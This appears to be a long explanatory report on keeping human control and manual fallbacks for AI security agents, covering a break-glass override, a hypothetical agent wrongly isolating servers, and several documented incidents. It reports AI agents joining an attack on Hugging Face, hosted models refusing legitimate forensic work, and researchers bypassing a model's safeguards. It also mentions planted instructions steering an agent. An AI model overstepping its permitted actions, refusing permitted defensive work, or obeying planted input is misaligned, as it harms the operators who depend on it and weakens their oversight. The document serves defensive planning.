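Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers check each change that engineers propose to the company's software. A coordinating agent combines their findings and blocks the change if it finds a critical fault. A human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the AI found. The system looks for this comment before the review begins, so the override still works when an AI provider has an outage.

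Cloudflare engineers used the break-glass override 288 times in 48,095 merge requests (0.6%) between 10 March and 9 April 2026. At nine or ten uses a day, someone could read about each case, whereas the concern at the Porto hospital was that notices were too frequent for that. Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other in the post and treats it as a sign that the reviewers seldom get in the way.

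It may be right, but the figure alone cannot show this. Most merge requests passed without a block, so engineers had no reason to override anything. The share of blocked requests that were overridden would be more informative, but the post doesn't give the number of blocked requests. It lists 7,425 critical findings, though one request can have several and the system repeats unresolved findings in later reviews. If 3,000 requests were blocked and all 288 overrides were among them, engineers would have overridden nearly one block in ten.

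The reasons for overrides also matter, but Cloudflare does not break them down. The option is meant for urgent repairs during an outage. Repeated overrides of the same mistaken finding would mean that the reviewer needs correcting, and overrides by one team that dislikes the checks would be misuse. An override rate near zero could mean that the reviewers are accurate, that engineers don't know about the option, or that they worry about how using it will look.

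A low override rate carries a different risk at the SOC than at Cloudflare, where an override lets work through a check and too many would let faulty code through. The SOC's override stops an agent, so using it too rarely would leave a harmful agent running. The aviation figure is alarming because it counts go-arounds only among the approaches that required one. As a share of all approaches, the 12 go-arounds in 10,000 come to 0.12%, which could be mistaken for evidence that pilots seldom need them. The SOC should likewise count stops only among the cases that called for one. If its agent met a trigger 20 times in three months and analysts stopped it three times, the override rate is 15%, not three in 40,000 alerts.

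## Keeping security analysts' direct access to their tools

After analysts stop the SOC agent, they have to undo what it did and take over its work, using the same tools it was operating. If they can reach those tools only through the agent, stopping it also cuts off their access.

### What SOC agents do without an analyst

A SOC agent works on top of older tools. The *endpoint tool* runs on each computer, records what programs do, and can *isolate* the machine by cutting all its network connections except the one to the security service. The identity service holds user accounts and can disable them, and firewalls block traffic. Playbook software runs fixed sequences of these actions.

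In *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, Velisaris describes how an IBM agent called ATOM handles an alert. ATOM first lists the tasks for the investigation. If it has too little information about the computer involved, it queries other agents connected to the company's inventory and endpoint tool. It may infer that the computer is a workstation from its name and network location. It then chooses a response, which can be a command sent directly to the endpoint tool, bypassing the playbook software.

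A conventional playbook stops when it lacks information. Velisaris gives the example of a rule that quarantines any non-server machine showing known malicious activity. The rule cannot run on a machine that nobody has classified. An agent that infers the missing classification saves analysts many lookups, but it also removes a protection, because it may mistake a server with an unusual name for a workstation and quarantine it.

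Other products act on user accounts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that acts on its own to contain threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high.

Microsoft's endpoint tool, Defender, can now isolate computers automatically too. In a case Microsoft published from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations center, Defender isolated a workstation without an analyst 128 seconds after first detecting an attack on it. The decision took 102 of those seconds and the isolation took 12. Microsoft says it holds these decisions to 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred should be of a healthy machine. Microsoft restricts the feature to workstations and releases each machine automatically after a time.

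### How analysts lose direct access

An organisation seldom decides to lock its analysts out of their tools. They lose access gradually, through decisions that each look sensible.

One way analysts can lose direct access to their tools is through a licence downgrade. Once an agent does most of the investigating, a security team may decide that a cheaper edition of the endpoint tool is good enough for its analysts. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, analysts on Defender's Plan 1 can isolate a computer by hand, but they need Plan 2 to open a remote session on it or collect a package of evidence from it. A team that moved down to Plan 1 would therefore have fewer ways to check whether a computer should be isolated.

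Analysts can also lose their permissions. To isolate a machine in Defender, a person needs both a role that covers remediation and access to the machine's group. An administrator reviewing these roles will find that the agent uses its role every day and that most analysts have not used theirs for months. Under the principle of least privilege, the administrator would remove those analysts' roles.

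Analysts who search logs by asking the agent in plain English stop writing searches in the log store's own language. If the AI vendor also stores the logs, an outage at the vendor cuts analysts off from both the agent and the logs. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security vendors founded in July 2026, has proposed a design that keeps a SOC's security data separate from its AI models, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The vendors mainly want to be able to swap models, but the separation would also let people read the data when no model is working.

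### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose the SOC's agent is a hosted service. It runs on the vendor's servers and calls each of the company's tools directly, so the company has no gateway where it can block the agent. One night, with two analysts on duty, the company starts using a new backup program that rewrites thousands of files on every company server. The agent mistakes this for ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment. It also mistakes the servers for workstations because their names follow a new pattern.

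- **2:10.** The agent isolates a server, and then about one more each minute.
- **2:13.** It isolates a server on the protected list. The endpoint tool sends the alert itself, so the analysts receive it even though the agent is at fault.
- **2:14.** The analysts try to stop the agent from its own console and get an error page. The runbook tells them to try only once.
- **2:16.** One analyst signs in to the endpoint tool with a personal account and deletes the agent's key. This tool checks the key at every request, so the isolations stop at once. (With an access token, they might have continued until it expired.) Seven servers are now off the network.
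- **2:18.** The other analyst opens the playbook software and finds twelve more isolations that the agent has queued there. They would still run, because they use the playbook software's own account. The analyst copies the queue, cancels the twelve jobs and pauses every playbook that isolates machines, disables accounts or blocks traffic. Playbooks that only collect information keep running.
- **2:22.** In the identity service, the analysts disable the agent's account. They see that the agent had disabled the account under which the backup program runs.
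- **2:25.** They sign in to the firewall with a local account and find a new rule that blocks the backup server's address.
- **2:28.** They search the raw logs for everything the agent's accounts have done since midnight, and find no further changes. Then they check what each isolated server was doing. On six of them, only the approved backup program was rewriting files. On the seventh, somebody had also signed in at 1:50 from an address the company has never seen before.
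- **2:45.** They re-enable the backup account, remove the firewall rule, release the least important of the six healthy servers and watch it for five minutes.
- **2:50.** They release the other five. Four reconnect and one does not respond. The seventh server stays isolated while they investigate the strange sign-in.

The analysts didn't release any servers until they had cleared the queue and read the logs. Releasing all seven straight away might have let an intruder back onto the network, because the agent could have been right about one server even if it was wrong about the other six.

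The analysts cut the agent off from the endpoint tool six minutes after the first isolation, and needed more than half an hour to check and repair the damage. Everything after 2:14 depended on accounts and permissions set up beforehand.

### The direct-access inventory

To find out whether its analysts could do the same, an organisation can list every kind of action its agent can take and record how a person would take or reverse that action without the agent. For this SOC, the inventory might look like this:

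| Action | Underlying tool | Human account | Way to undo it | Shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Endpoint tool | Analyst's own account, with permission to isolate and release | Release in the tool; forced release on the machine if it does not respond | The tool's cloud service; company sign-in |
| Disable a user account | Identity service | Analyst's own account, with permission to manage users | Re-enable the account, with a new password if someone may have stolen the old one | The identity service, which may also sign analysts in to other tools |
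| Block traffic | Firewall | Local account on the firewall | Delete the rule or restore the saved rules | Network between the analysts and the firewall |
| Start a playbook | Playbook software | Analyst's own account, with permission to pause and cancel | Cancel waiting jobs; reverse finished ones in the tools they changed | Keys stored in the playbook software |
| Close an alert | Alert queue and log store | Analyst's own account, with permission to search raw logs | Reopen the alert and investigate it | Log storage, if the AI vendor runs it |
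| Use the agent's own keys | Identity service and each tool's list of keys | Senior analyst's account, with permission to revoke keys | Issue new keys after a review | Company sign-in |

The last column shows which failures would cut off access to several tools at once. Three of the tools depend on company sign-in in some form, so the team should have a local or emergency account for each of them.

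Closing an alert belongs in the inventory even though it changes nothing on the network. When the agent dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, nobody complains as they soon would about an isolated server. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach of the phone-software maker 3CX to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence, and offers four tests to apply before letting an agent close alerts. After stopping a faulty agent, the analysts should therefore also reopen the alerts it closed that night.

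An entry in the table is unverified until someone has tried it. An analyst can isolate a spare laptop, disable a test user and block an unused address, then reverse all three, in well under an hour. This test is worth repeating whenever the company changes a licence or reviews its permissions, because those changes are likely to make an entry wrong without anyone noticing.

### When an isolated machine does not respond

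One of the healthy servers did not reconnect at 2:50. If the endpoint tool were Microsoft Defender, the release command would travel over the server's connection to the Defender cloud service, the only connection that isolation leaves open. Microsoft warns that an isolated machine cannot reach this service if it sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), and may not recover if it depends on a web proxy.

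For such cases Microsoft provides a script that forces the release. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* lists the steps to try in order: disconnect the VPN, restart the machine, then download the script from the machine's page in Defender. Since the machine is off the network, someone has to carry the script to it and run it there.

According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, the script has several limits:

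- It works only on the machine for which someone downloaded it, and it expires after three days. A team cannot keep a stock of these scripts in a safe.
- Downloading it requires the Defender portal and an account with administrator or security-settings permissions. It helps when the machine does not respond, but not when the portal is down.
- The machine must run Windows 10 or 11, in version 21H2 or 22H2, with a particular update installed. The list includes no edition of Windows Server.

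The last limit matters most in this incident. Defender can fully isolate servers that run Windows Server 2012 R2 or later, but Microsoft does not list any of them as supporting forced release. The analysts may therefore have no documented way to force the stuck server back onto the network. The team should test forced release on a spare server and prepare another route, such as moving the service to a standby machine. Ending isolation is simpler on Linux, where it only takes changing or adding a rule in iptables, the built-in firewall, but an intruder with administrator rights on the machine could do the same.

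The script can fail even on a supported machine. In *Remove a wiped device from Defender For Endpoint isolation* (2024), a forum thread started by The_Red_Telletubby, it produced errors when someone ran it in PowerShell. Another user pointed out that it was written for Windows' older Command Prompt. Rehearsing the procedure once before an emergency would have exposed the mistake.

Two other details of Defender could mislead the analysts. If a machine is switched off when the agent orders its isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. A server that was down for maintenance on Sunday night could drop off the network on Tuesday, long after the analysts deleted the agent's key, so they need to check for pending isolation orders. Isolating a server that runs virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V also cuts off all of those virtual machines, so the analysts may see twenty servers offline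 when they need to release only one.

Mistakes that isolate many machines take longer to reverse. Software can send release commands in bulk, but Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* limited calls to 100 a minute and 1,500 an hour in 2024. At that rate, releasing 6,000 machines would take more than three hours, so analysts would need a list of which to release first.

### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

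Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to defend itself against a real intruder without knowing who it was. The intruder was the group of OpenAI agents under test that had joined an attack on another company's systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

AI helped find the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in security records. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several of these signals. The early probes had each been too weak to escalate on their own, according to SANS Institute, a security training organisation whose research chief at the time co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack.

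Hugging Face then revoked the affected credentials, removed the intruder from its systems and rebuilt the compromised machines. These measures acted on its own accounts and computers, so they worked without anyone knowing whose agents were behind the attack. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's staff and agents had already stopped the attack when OpenAI's teams made contact, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after it was stopped.

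Hosted AI models refused much of the forensic work. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. TechTarget reports that Hugging Face's engineers later named Claude Opus and Fable as models that "largely refused".

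The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the attack data, and any credentials in it, in-house. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel on the breach, reports that rebuilding the timelines took about a day instead of three or four.

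Hugging Face reports refusals only in the log analysis, so the refusals do not seem to have affected detection. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, writes that switching models delayed the response but does not say by how long. It adds that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, which is true of few security operations centres. That business also gives Hugging Face some interest in recommending such models. However, Hugging Face says in its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for vetted defenders.

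A refusal is a problem for an organisation that has prepared only for an AI system that is down or misbehaving, because the model is working as its provider intended but the analyst still has to do the work some other way. Refusals are also hard to predict. TechTarget describes an exercise at the security firm ExtraHop in which agents had to investigate an attack on a known flaw in Windows. Many models refused when the question named the flaw. Most completed the task when the team described the same attack as a server making unusual connections, but one refused however the team worded the request.

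The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that published the post-mortem, advises organisations to check that their backup model can analyse malicious code during a live response. It also recommends an exercise in which the usual model refuses requests. Cisco Talos suggests measuring how often refusals happen. It also describes a gateway that sends refused requests to a smaller model that the security operations centre (SOC) controls, though this gives the SOC a second AI system to maintain.

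A reserve model is useful only if people can access the logs it is supposed to read. On the SANS panel, Rob Lee compared investigating with AI to riding an electric bicycle. He said analysts could still pedal without the motor because the underlying techniques are about twenty years old. To investigate without AI, however, analysts need their own access to the raw records.

Logs were not always enough, though. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the agents had left test code that looked exactly like real rootkits, malware that hides deep in a system. If an intruder or a SOC's own agent leaves misleading traces like these, restoring a machine from a known good copy may be quicker than proving it is healthy.

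### Does pausing the agent help a fast attacker?

Several authors argue that people are too slow for this kind of defence. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) urges defenders to let AI find and fix threats at machine speed. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that AI now lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses at that speed. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US agency issued new guidance on defence in December. On this view, a SOC that pauses its agent opens a gap in its defences when a gap is most dangerous.

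The size of the gap depends on why the analysts paused the agent. Suppose a company faces ten serious intrusions a year and pauses its agent for four hours. If intrusions begin at random times, the chance that one begins during the pause is about 0.5%. If handling that intrusion by hand would cost an extra $500,000, the expected cost of the pause is about $2,300. An agent that wrongly isolates one healthy server a minute, at a cost of $1,000 each, does that much damage in less than three minutes.

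But the agent may be misbehaving because of an attack. An intruder may have planted instructions in its input, or may be staging suspicious events so that it isolates healthy servers and the analysts switch it off. If the chance of an attack in progress is 20%, the expected cost of the same pause rises to $100,000. The figures are invented, but they show that the objection is weak for an ordinary fault and strong for one an attacker may have caused, and at 2:16 the analysts do not know which kind they have.

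Analysts can reduce the harm if they are wrong by taking away only some of the agent's powers. If its mistakes all concern servers, it can keep the power to isolate workstations. Microsoft's automatic isolation has much the same limit, and it ends automatically, which reduces the harm from a mistake. On servers a company cannot do without, such as those that handle sign-in or name lookup, Microsoft Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic so that they keep working. A SOC could restrict its agent in the same way from the start.

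Recommendation-only mode goes further. The agent still investigates and proposes actions, but an analyst carries them out using their own account. In the QNET case, most of the 128 seconds went on reaching a decision, which software would still do in this mode. If an analyst had taken three minutes to approve it, the isolation would have come about five minutes after detection instead of two. Microsoft says only that a human delay "could have been the difference", so whether those three minutes would have mattered is unknown. QNET is also a single case that the vendor chose to publish. Like other partial stops, recommendation-only mode is unsuitable if an attacker may control the agent.

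Fixed rules can run without any model. The quarantine rule that Velisaris describes would still work with the agent switched off, provided the company keeps its server list up to date. Such rules are fast, but they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Decoys can help catch some of these. The SANS panel recommends fake credentials that no legitimate person or program has a reason to use. A rule that isolates any workstation where someone tries one works without identifying the attack, and it should rarely be wrong. The rules need to run in the endpoint tool or the playbook software under their own account, because otherwise revoking the agent's keys will switch them off too.

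The Hugging Face case gives some support to both sides. No human team could have read 17,000 events as quickly as its models did. But the intrusion lasted about four days, even with AI sorting the security records. Faster models would not have helped much with an alert that nobody had read yet. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

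The objection still holds where an attack is too new for the fixed rules to catch and fast enough to spread before an analyst can act. It is stronger for a company with nobody on duty at night, where a full pause might last until morning. Such a company has good reason to leave automatic isolation of workstations running, with a time limit on each isolation, and to give the agent no power over servers. A larger SOC can pause more, but it should treat any unexplained pause as a possible attack and call in more analysts at once.

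## Doing the work without the AI system

Calling in more analysts helps only if the company has enough of them and they know which alerts to read first. Suppose the SOC agent handles 1,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are critical, and a person needs 20 minutes for each. Breaks, meetings and handovers leave an analyst about 6.5 working hours in a shift. Then:

analysts needed = alerts × minutes per alert ÷ (60 × working hours)

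Reading the critical alerts takes 100 × 20 ÷ 390 = 5.1 analysts a day, which rounds up to six. Reading all 1,000 alerts takes 51.3, which rounds up to 52. A company that bought an agent so it could manage with eight analysts can't find another 44 at short notice. Its fallback has to define a minimum service that specifies which work people will do by hand and which will wait. Eight analysts can read 156 alerts a day, which covers the critical ones but leaves about 840 unread. Managers should accept that figure in advance, since the analysts on shift can't change it.

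The calculation holds only if somebody knows which 100 alerts are critical. If the agent does the sorting, nobody will know this once the agent is gone. Analysts who spent one minute on each of the 1,000 alerts to find the critical ones would need almost 17 more hours a day, which raises the minimum from six analysts to eight. A fixed rule in the alert queue, such as "any alert from a server on the protected list", avoids this work but will misclassify some alerts.

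Alerts also arrive unevenly. Two analysts on each of three shifts can together read 39 alerts per shift, which is enough if the critical ones are spread through the day. If 60 arrive in one night, 21 have to wait. Keeping six analysts on duty every day requires employing at least nine, if each works a five-day week.

### Writing the runbook

AWS recommends that an organisation start with a list of every critical process that depends on its agents, judge what would happen to each without them, and write runbooks for the most serious first. It helps to record how soon the harm begins, because that determines who has to be on call. For the company in the example, the list might look like this:

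| Work the agent does | Serious harm begins after | Minimum service by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to critical alerts | Minutes | All 100 a day |
| Unlock staff accounts | An hour or so | Help desk unlocks accounts for people on shift |
| Read the other 900 alerts | Days | A random sample of 50 a day |
| Write the weekly threat report | Weeks | None |

The alerts in this table add up to 150 a day, just within the reach of eight analysts.

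The instructions should suit a competent person who has never done the task. For a critical alert, the runbook might read:

1. Claim the alert in the queue under your own name, so that nobody else takes it.
2. Look up the computer in the printed inventory. Note its inventory number, its owner and whether it is on the protected list.
3. Run the saved search for everything the computer did in the past 24 hours.
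4. If the search shows an unknown program or sign-in, isolate the computer, unless it is on the protected list. For a protected computer, telephone the senior analyst.
5. Write down the alert number, the inventory number, the time, what you did and why.
6. If you have no answer after 30 minutes, hand the alert to the senior analyst.

The contact list should include staff, their substitutes, and the emergency lines of the model provider and the endpoint tool's supplier. AWS calls for a process to keep these details current. In practice, this means having a named person call every number on a fixed date.

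According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous failure is storing a runbook on the infrastructure it is supposed to work around, so the people on call need offline copies. An agent that can edit the company's documents could also change or delete the runbook while misbehaving, so its credentials should not give it write access to the master copy.

### Triggers that measure the work

AWS's example of a trigger for manual work is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. A SOC would need to add a minimum number of requests, such as ten. At 1,000 alerts a day, about ten arrive in 15 minutes, but on a quiet night there may be only three, and without a minimum, two failed requests would set off the trigger.

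An agent that fails 40% of the time is a worse problem. It never reaches the 50% threshold, yet it leaves 400 alerts a day unhandled, including about 40 critical ones. Lowering the threshold would help here but would still miss an agent that is only slow.

A better trigger measures the work instead of the agent. If any critical alert has waited 30 minutes without a decision, people start handling critical alerts by hand. This trigger works whether the supplier has an outage, the agent is stuck or the model refuses the request. But it can't detect an agent that decides quickly and wrongly, so the SOC also needs the triggers for misbehaviour, such as one that fires when the agent disconnects a protected server.

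The clock behind the trigger should run in the alert queue, outside the agent, and the alarm should name the runbook to start.

### Conventional automation before manual work

Traditional automation, as well as people, can take over an AI system's work. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, power stations and water works. It asks owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual work. It also asks them to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, and to write into their emergency procedures how staff can bypass or replace the AI.

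An AI system at a pumping station might choose when to run each pump to take advantage of cheap electricity. If it fails, an ordinary controller can start a pump when the water in the tank falls to a set level and stop it when the water reaches a higher one. The station pays more for power, but nobody has to watch the tank. Staff need to run the pumps by hand only if that controller also fails.

The same middle step saves a lot of work in the SOC. If fixed rules can settle 600 of the 1,000 daily alerts, reading the rest takes 21 analysts instead of the 52 needed to read all 1,000. This company still doesn't have that many, but if it borrowed a few people from other teams, it could now read far more alerts than the minimum.

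Older automation is a usable fallback only while somebody maintains it. A pump controller set up for a tank that has since been replaced may overflow the new one. The handover can also cause trouble. If the AI has three pumps running and the controller starts as if all of them were off, the change may send a surge through the pipes. The controller should read the state of the equipment before it takes over.

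Some products have no conventional system to fall back on, because the AI is built in and depends on the vendor's cloud. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on their premises or without a continuous connection, and to specify in the contract when the operator can switch off AI features. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for its thresholds, which would differ between a dam and a bottling line. CISA also advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment.

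### Parallel, sampled and paper fallbacks

An organisation can run a manual process all the time alongside the AI, do a sample of the work by hand, or keep the process only as a document. The table compares the yearly cost of each option for the 100 critical alerts a day. The cost of the document-only option is based on six analysts spending two hours on each of four discussion exercises and a full shift on each of two drills, which is the frequency AWS recommends.

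| Fallback | Work by hand in normal times | Analyst-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | All 100 critical alerts a day | About 1,870 |
| Sampled | 10 critical alerts a day | About 190 |
| Paper only | Exercises and drills | About 20 |

Each step down costs roughly a tenth as much as the one above it.

A parallel process can take over immediately, because the people are already working and have the permissions and current information they need. Analysts can also catch the agent's mistakes the same day, as long as they reach their own conclusions before they see the agent's. But running a parallel process removes most of the savings that led the company to buy the agent. It makes sense for a small amount of work where even a short gap is intolerable, or for the first weeks after a company introduces an agent.

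Sampling keeps the procedure in working order and catches some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent misjudges 1% of critical alerts, ten checks a day will find a mistake about once every ten days. The sample must be random and include alerts the agent closed, because analysts who choose their own will tend to pick the interesting ones. Sampling takes only half an analyst's time, so it doesn't supply the staff for an emergency. When the agent stops, the company still has to find six analysts from other teams or from a contractor on retainer.

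A paper process costs little but can fail without anyone noticing. Permissions lapse, the forms refer to a tool the company has replaced, and the people who wrote the steps leave. It also does the least to prevent people from losing skills they seldom use. It is good enough for tasks that can wait a few days, because that leaves time to repair the instructions.

The SOC could sensibly sample the critical alerts, keep a paper procedure for unlocking accounts, and have no fallback for the weekly report.

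### Hospitals without their record systems

Hospitals have long had to work by hand when a computer system fails, and most keep paper forms for this. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 patient-safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event linked to an outage of the record system. Of these, 37 concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned medication. Many of the problems arose in identifying patients and passing on clinical information.

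In 35 of the 76 reports, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. In another 21, staff carried out the procedure successfully, but a safety event still occurred. The remaining 20 fell into neither group.

Like published outage reports, these figures can't show how often the procedures fail, because they omit outages that pass smoothly. But they do show where the manual process fails. A record system attaches the right name to each blood sample automatically, while on paper somebody has to do it every time. The equivalent in the SOC is the computer's inventory number, which is why the runbook above requires it twice.

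A later study, *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen et al., 2019), found that laboratory results at two American hospitals took an average of 62% longer during outages. The estimate is rough because the paper records were incomplete. The 17 staff interviewed blamed much of the delay on missing or wrong paperwork. If handling the SOC's alerts by hand also took 62% longer than planned, each alert would need about 32 minutes instead of 20, and the critical ones would need nine analysts instead of six. A company should therefore base its planned time per alert on a timed drill.

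Longer outages may cause deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that among Medicare patients already in an American hospital when a ransomware attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four. Ransomware can disable scanners, telephones and laboratory equipment as well as records, so the increase reflects the whole disruption, not just the switch to paper. The attacked hospitals also treated fewer patients in the first week, a form of minimum service that probably few had planned.

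### The San Francisco power cut

When the right action is unclear, a Waymo driverless taxi can send a question to a remote assistance worker. The car uses the answer but continues to drive itself. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars sent so many requests for help that the workers could not keep up.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation backed up, and cars stood in the road while they waited for an answer.

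SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law has since limited such waits to 30 seconds.

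SFCTA puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports company data, cited by city officials, that count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, though a single car may have stopped several times. People had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases, or about 4% of the stops, so most of the cars needed only an answer from remote staff.

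Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). A calculation with invented rates shows how a team of that size can keep up on ordinary days but be overwhelmed within half an hour. If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute to a team that can answer 70. If 800 cars in one city then meet traffic lights that are out and send four requests an hour each, the total rises to 90 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost nine minutes to reach a person.

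The team in this example can cover the fleet as long as the cars get into difficulty separately. A power cut affects hundreds at once, a common-cause failure that the team can't cover. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That is mostly fair, but the cars' design contributed. Asking a person for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car, but it becomes hazardous when hundreds of cars ask at once and have to wait for an answer. Waymo says it introduced these requests in its early deployment and is now adapting them to its present scale.

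More staff would have helped only up to a point. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. That order is difficult to arrange when remote workers deal with each car separately.

Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Wang reports that it can now send one instruction to the whole fleet in a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic signals don't have to request instructions. SFCTA says the company also has a system for ranking problems by urgency. Reducing the work in advance is often easier than finding people to do it. In November 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

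A security operations center (SOC) faces a similar surge when one faulty update sets off 500 alerts in ten minutes. Its runbook should let a senior analyst handle a whole group of alerts with one decision. For example, the analyst could keep every computer that installed the update on the network and check five of them in detail.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The power cut lasted hours or days, depending on the district, but a company can lose its model for much longer. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all its users. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report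 that Perez cites.

The models were still working when the order came. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It disputed that the report's findings justified a recall, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The dispute was about what people might do with Fable 5, which kept working normally for customers whose agents ran on it until Anthropic switched it off.

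Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Its users had gone nearly 19 days without it, counting from the order. No measure of the agent's health could have predicted the loss, but an availability trigger would have fired within minutes.

A runbook written for a two-hour outage would have been little help by the second week. Analysts can work overtime for a night, but not for 19 days. Under the minimum service described earlier, about 16,000 of the SOC's less urgent alerts would have gone unread in that time. The runbook therefore needs a second stage, perhaps starting after 24 hours, in which the company brings in contractors, tightens its fixed rules and prepares another model.

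Switching to another model was the easiest remedy in June, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so most customers had probably been using an older model the week before and could return to it. Replacing a model after a year of adjusting prompts and tools to it would take longer. An organisation can prepare by keeping a second set of agent settings for another model, preferably from a different supplier, and testing them whenever it changes the agent.

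A second model is only a partial safeguard, because one government can restrict several suppliers. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in the same period at the US government's request. The SOC should still be able to provide its minimum service without any model.

### Returning the work to the system

An agent that resumes where it left off may repeat what people did in its absence, such as paying an invoice.

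The simplest protection against doing a task twice is a reference number that people and the agent share. If a clerk pays an invoice by hand under the invoice's existing number, the payment system can reject a second payment with that number when the agent works through its old queue. This requires the clerk to use the existing number and the payment system to check for repeats, and the organisation can test both before an emergency.

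For the SOC agent, the return might go as follows:

1. Keep its credentials disabled, and delete or set aside whatever is left in its queues.
2. Choose a changeover time. Alerts that arrived earlier stay with the analysts, and later ones will go to the agent.
3. Enter the handwritten records, matching each to its alert number. At two minutes each, 150 records take five hours. After 19 days there would be 2,850, which take 95 hours, so it is better to enter them every day.
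4. Compare the records with the tools. The endpoint tool may list a computer as isolated although an analyst wrote that it was released at 3:10. The release may have failed, or somebody may have isolated the computer again. A person should find out which before changing anything.
5. Mark the alerts that people dealt with as closed, with the reason, so that the agent does not reopen them.
6. Test the agent on 100 past alerts to which the analysts know the answers, including some from the outage. If it gets all 100 right, its error rate on such alerts is probably below 3%.
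7. Start it in recommendation-only mode, then restore its powers one at a time, beginning with those that are easiest to reverse.

AWS leaves each organisation to set its own criteria for going back to automated work, and these should be as definite as the triggers. If the agent only has to be "working normally", tired analysts may hand back the work too soon. The SOC might require a perfect score in step 6, a full day of recommendations without a serious mistake, and no unexplained differences from step 4. If the agent meets a trigger during its first day back, the analysts return to manual work without further discussion.

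The test in step 6 is necessary even when the AI system wasn't at fault, because the system may have changed by the time it comes back. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A SOC asks about attacks, so its agent might have received more refusals in July than in June, or some answers from a different model.

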